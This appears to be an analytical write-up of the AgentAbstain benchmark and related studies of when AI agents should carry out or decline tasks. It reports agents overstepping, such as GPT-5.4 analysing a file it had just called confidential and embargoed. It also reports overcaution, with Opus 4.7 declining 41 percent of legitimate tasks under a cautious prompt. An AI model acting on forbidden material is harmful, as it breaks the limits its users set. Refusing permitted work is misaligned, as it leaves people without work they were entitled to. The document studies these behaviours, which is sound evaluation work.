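The 17 models averaged 80.6 percent for acting, 59.1 percent for abstaining, and 45.7 percent on pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5 percent, and GPT-4o the lowest, 33 percent. Thirteen models scored below 50 percent on pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained more accurately than it acted.

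Tasks with insufficient tools were easiest, with an average paired accuracy of 67 percent, and tasks with conflicting evidence were hardest, at 28 percent. Requests with contradictory constraints were also hard. The models carried out 90 percent of the sound versions but declined only 41 percent of the contradictory ones. Models seem to detect a missing or broken tool more easily than a conflict between two pieces of information. Whether the problem was visible at the start or only appeared during the task made little difference.

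Three of the scenarios reveal the problem only in a tool's output, and agents failed about 37 percent of those runs. In 74 percent of the failures, the agent carried on after the output appeared. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote that a file was confidential and embargoed, then analysed it anyway.

In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' results, every model's paired accuracy is within five points of its act accuracy multiplied by its abstain accuracy, which is roughly what unrelated results would produce. Whether a model correctly goes ahead on one version therefore does little to predict whether it will hold back on the other. The paper concludes more broadly that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. But act accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the work, so these results can't show how abstention relates to general ability.

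### A tie between opposite profiles

The two leading models have almost the same paired accuracy but make different mistakes.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Act accuracy | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Abstain accuracy | 65.4% | 79.0% |
| Paired accuracy | 59.5% | 59.4% |
| Conditioned abstention rate | 65.7% | 77.6% |

Gemini passed 35 pairs that Opus failed, and Opus passed 36 that Gemini failed. The published scores put Gemini ahead, but they leave out runs that ended without a usable answer, usually because the agent reached the 30-turn limit. If those runs counted as failures, Opus would lead by 58.2 to 57.4 percent.

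A company choosing between them should consider how often its agent will need to abstain. AgentAbstain has equal numbers of tasks to carry out and to decline, which is unlikely to match ordinary use. If only 5 percent of requests called for abstention, Gemini would pass 89 percent of the time and Opus 77 percent. Opus would still be the better choice if wrongly going ahead were much more costly than failing to carry out a legitimate request. At that 5 percent rate, the break-even ratio is

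> (0.140 × 0.95) / (0.136 × 0.05) ≈ 20

where 0.140 is Gemini's lead in act accuracy and 0.136 is Opus's lead in abstain accuracy. A factor of 20 is plausible for bank transfers but not for drafting emails.

### Telling tasks apart and leaning towards action

An agent may abstain more often because it recognises problems better or because it is more cautious about everything. Signal-detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar and psychologists then applied to perception, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of should-abstain tasks on which an agent abstains, and *F* the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains needlessly. Then:

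> *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
>
> *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Discrimination, *d′*, measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of task apart. The criterion, *c*, measures the agent's general tendency to act or abstain, and a positive value here means it leans towards acting.

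Suppose one agent abstains on 80 percent of the tasks it should decline and 20 percent of those it should carry out. Its *d′* is 1.68 and its *c* is 0. A bolder agent abstains on 50 percent of the first group and 4.6 percent of the second. Its *d′* is also about 1.68, but its *c* is 0.84. The two agents are equally good at telling the tasks apart, but the bolder one needs stronger evidence before it abstains.

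On AgentAbstain, Opus 4.7 has a *c* of 0.01 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has one of 0.56, so much of the difference between their profiles is in boldness. Gemini's *d′* is also higher, at 2.06 against 1.73, but the confidence intervals overlap. Across all the models, *d′* ranges from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini, which is too wide a range for boldness alone to explain. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while *d′* hardly changed, so the newer model was more inclined to act but little better at distinguishing when to act.

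The distinction matters to developers because they can easily change an agent's general tendency to act or abstain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt instructing the agent to check whether the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask a question if it was not.

| Model | Paired accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% → 62.9% | 1.49 → 1.90 | 0.85 → 0.24 |
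| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% → 58.2% | 1.32 → 1.80 | 0.76 → 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% → 51.2% | 1.73 → 1.77 | 0.01 → −0.65 |

The two bold models improved greatly. Opus, which was already close to neutral, became too cautious and abstained on 41 percent of the tasks it should have carried out. Gemini 3 Flash, which had ranked 14th, scored above the published best of 59.5 percent with the added paragraph, so that figure isn't the limit of what these models can do.

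The paragraph also improved discrimination in the two bold models, perhaps because its writers knew the eight scenarios and named most of them. A milder, one-sentence version changed *c* in all three models but barely changed DeepSeek's *d′*. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safe and unsafe requests.

A single accuracy score can hide opposite tendencies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on When2Call, a test of when to use a tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, so gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often. By adjusting models' internal activations, Dong, Hu and colleagues could shift this tendency without a significant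 change in discrimination. They also note that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. AgentAbstain's values of *c* can therefore rank models within that benchmark, but they aren't comparable with values from other benchmarks.

### How far to trust the results

GPT-5.4 wrote all of AgentAbstain's tasks and environments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Three of the benchmark's authors reviewed a sample of the pairs and found nearly all of them well designed. Three outside annotators later reviewed 40 other pairs and approved 92.5 to 95 percent of them.

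Most of the tasks may be sound, but some of the "correct" abstentions are debatable. In one conflicting-evidence task, location records put the user at two places about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider this implausible for a pedestrian and expected the agent to report a conflict. None of the models they examined did, and some responses suggested that the user was in transit. That explanation is reasonable unless the task established that the user was on foot, since the implied speed is about 42 kilometres per hour. In 16 other pairs, at least 16 models carried out the first version and at most one declined the second. This could reflect a weakness the models share, or most people might go ahead with these tasks too. Data on human performance would help to settle this, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't collect any.

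GPT-5.4 is also the judge as well as one of the 17 models tested. There is little sign that it favours models from its own family. GPT-5.5's paired accuracy was 52.6 percent with GPT-5.4 as judge, and 51.2 and 55.2 percent with two judges made by other companies. GPT-5.4's verdicts differed from the human majority on 4 of 200 responses in one check and 2 of 80 in another. The judge's prompt states whether the agent should act or abstain, which could bias the judge towards passing the agent. The prompt also includes a hint about the task's category. A test found that this hint changed about 1.5 percent of verdicts, but it isn't clear whether the test also covered the statement of expected behaviour.

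Each model attempted each task only once. The 95 percent confidence intervals for paired accuracy are about 5.5 points either side, so most gaps between neighbouring models are weak evidence that one is better. GPT-5.5's overall score varied little across three complete runs, at 52.6, 53.5 and 55.1 percent, but its results on individual pairs were much less stable, with about a fifth changing between runs.

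Each published score applies to a model in a particular harness, and changing the harness can affect the score more than chance does. The closed models all ran in their own developers' software, while the open-weight models ran in the OpenClaw harness. Moving Kimi K2.5 to OpenAI's harness raised its paired accuracy from 33.5 to 45.4 percent. Opus 4.7 rose from 59.1 to 64.1 percent when it moved to OpenClaw, where it abstained more and acted less. GPT-5.5 lost 2.5 points when it moved to OpenClaw.

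### Other studies of when agents stop

According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a concurrent study by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) adapted two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and the simulated online shop WebShop, by making some tasks impossible. The shop may not have the item the user wants, or a task may lack something it depends on. The study measures how quickly agents stop as well as whether they do, since an agent that searches for a missing product for an hour before giving up wastes time and money. AgentAbstain's four scores do not measure such delays, though a separate analysis found that agents that abstained correctly after discovering a problem made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further calls, depending on the model. AgentAbstain also covers problems that the adapted tasks leave out, such as high-stakes requests and conflicting evidence.

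*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs possible and impossible versions of tasks from Terminal-Bench and the retail section of τ²-bench. Some of the impossible versions are traps, in which the agent can find the obstacle only by reading the environment, so it should start the task and then stop. The test grades the possible versions by the original benchmarks' rules, so its score for acting is closer to a measure of completed work than AgentAbstain's.

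In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) test a safeguard that runs alongside the agent. It blocks a tool call if the agent lacks a required input, can't confirm something the call depends on, or has no authorisation. It then directs the agent to ask, check or hand over the task. In 144 scenarios, the safeguard blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and achieved 75 to 92 percent usability on authorised ones. Readers need both rates, because a safeguard that blocked everything would score 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second.

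AgentAbstain's published results stop at GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and models of similar age. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on a different benchmark, HERA-Bench. It has 60 pairs in which the request is the same and only the environment differs, so the agent can't detect the problem from the wording. With a basic harness, GPT-5.6-Luna got 48.3 percent of the pairs right and GPT-6-Astra 70 percent.

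Luo, Wen and colleagues then used a language model to repeatedly improve the harness, based on GPT-5.6-Luna's failures on separate training tasks. The new harness raised Luna's paired accuracy to 70 percent, matching GPT-6-Astra with the basic harness, at an estimated 85 percent lower cost per episode. Luna completed more of the possible tasks (76.7 percent, up from 68.3) and declined more of the impossible ones (83.3 percent, up from 61.7), so the gain wasn't just from added caution. The same harness raised the paired accuracy of 19 other models by an average of 12.5 points. Because the tasks differ from AgentAbstain's, the scores can't be used to measure how much newer models have improved on that benchmark. With only 60 pairs, a score of 70 percent also has a margin of error of about 12 points.
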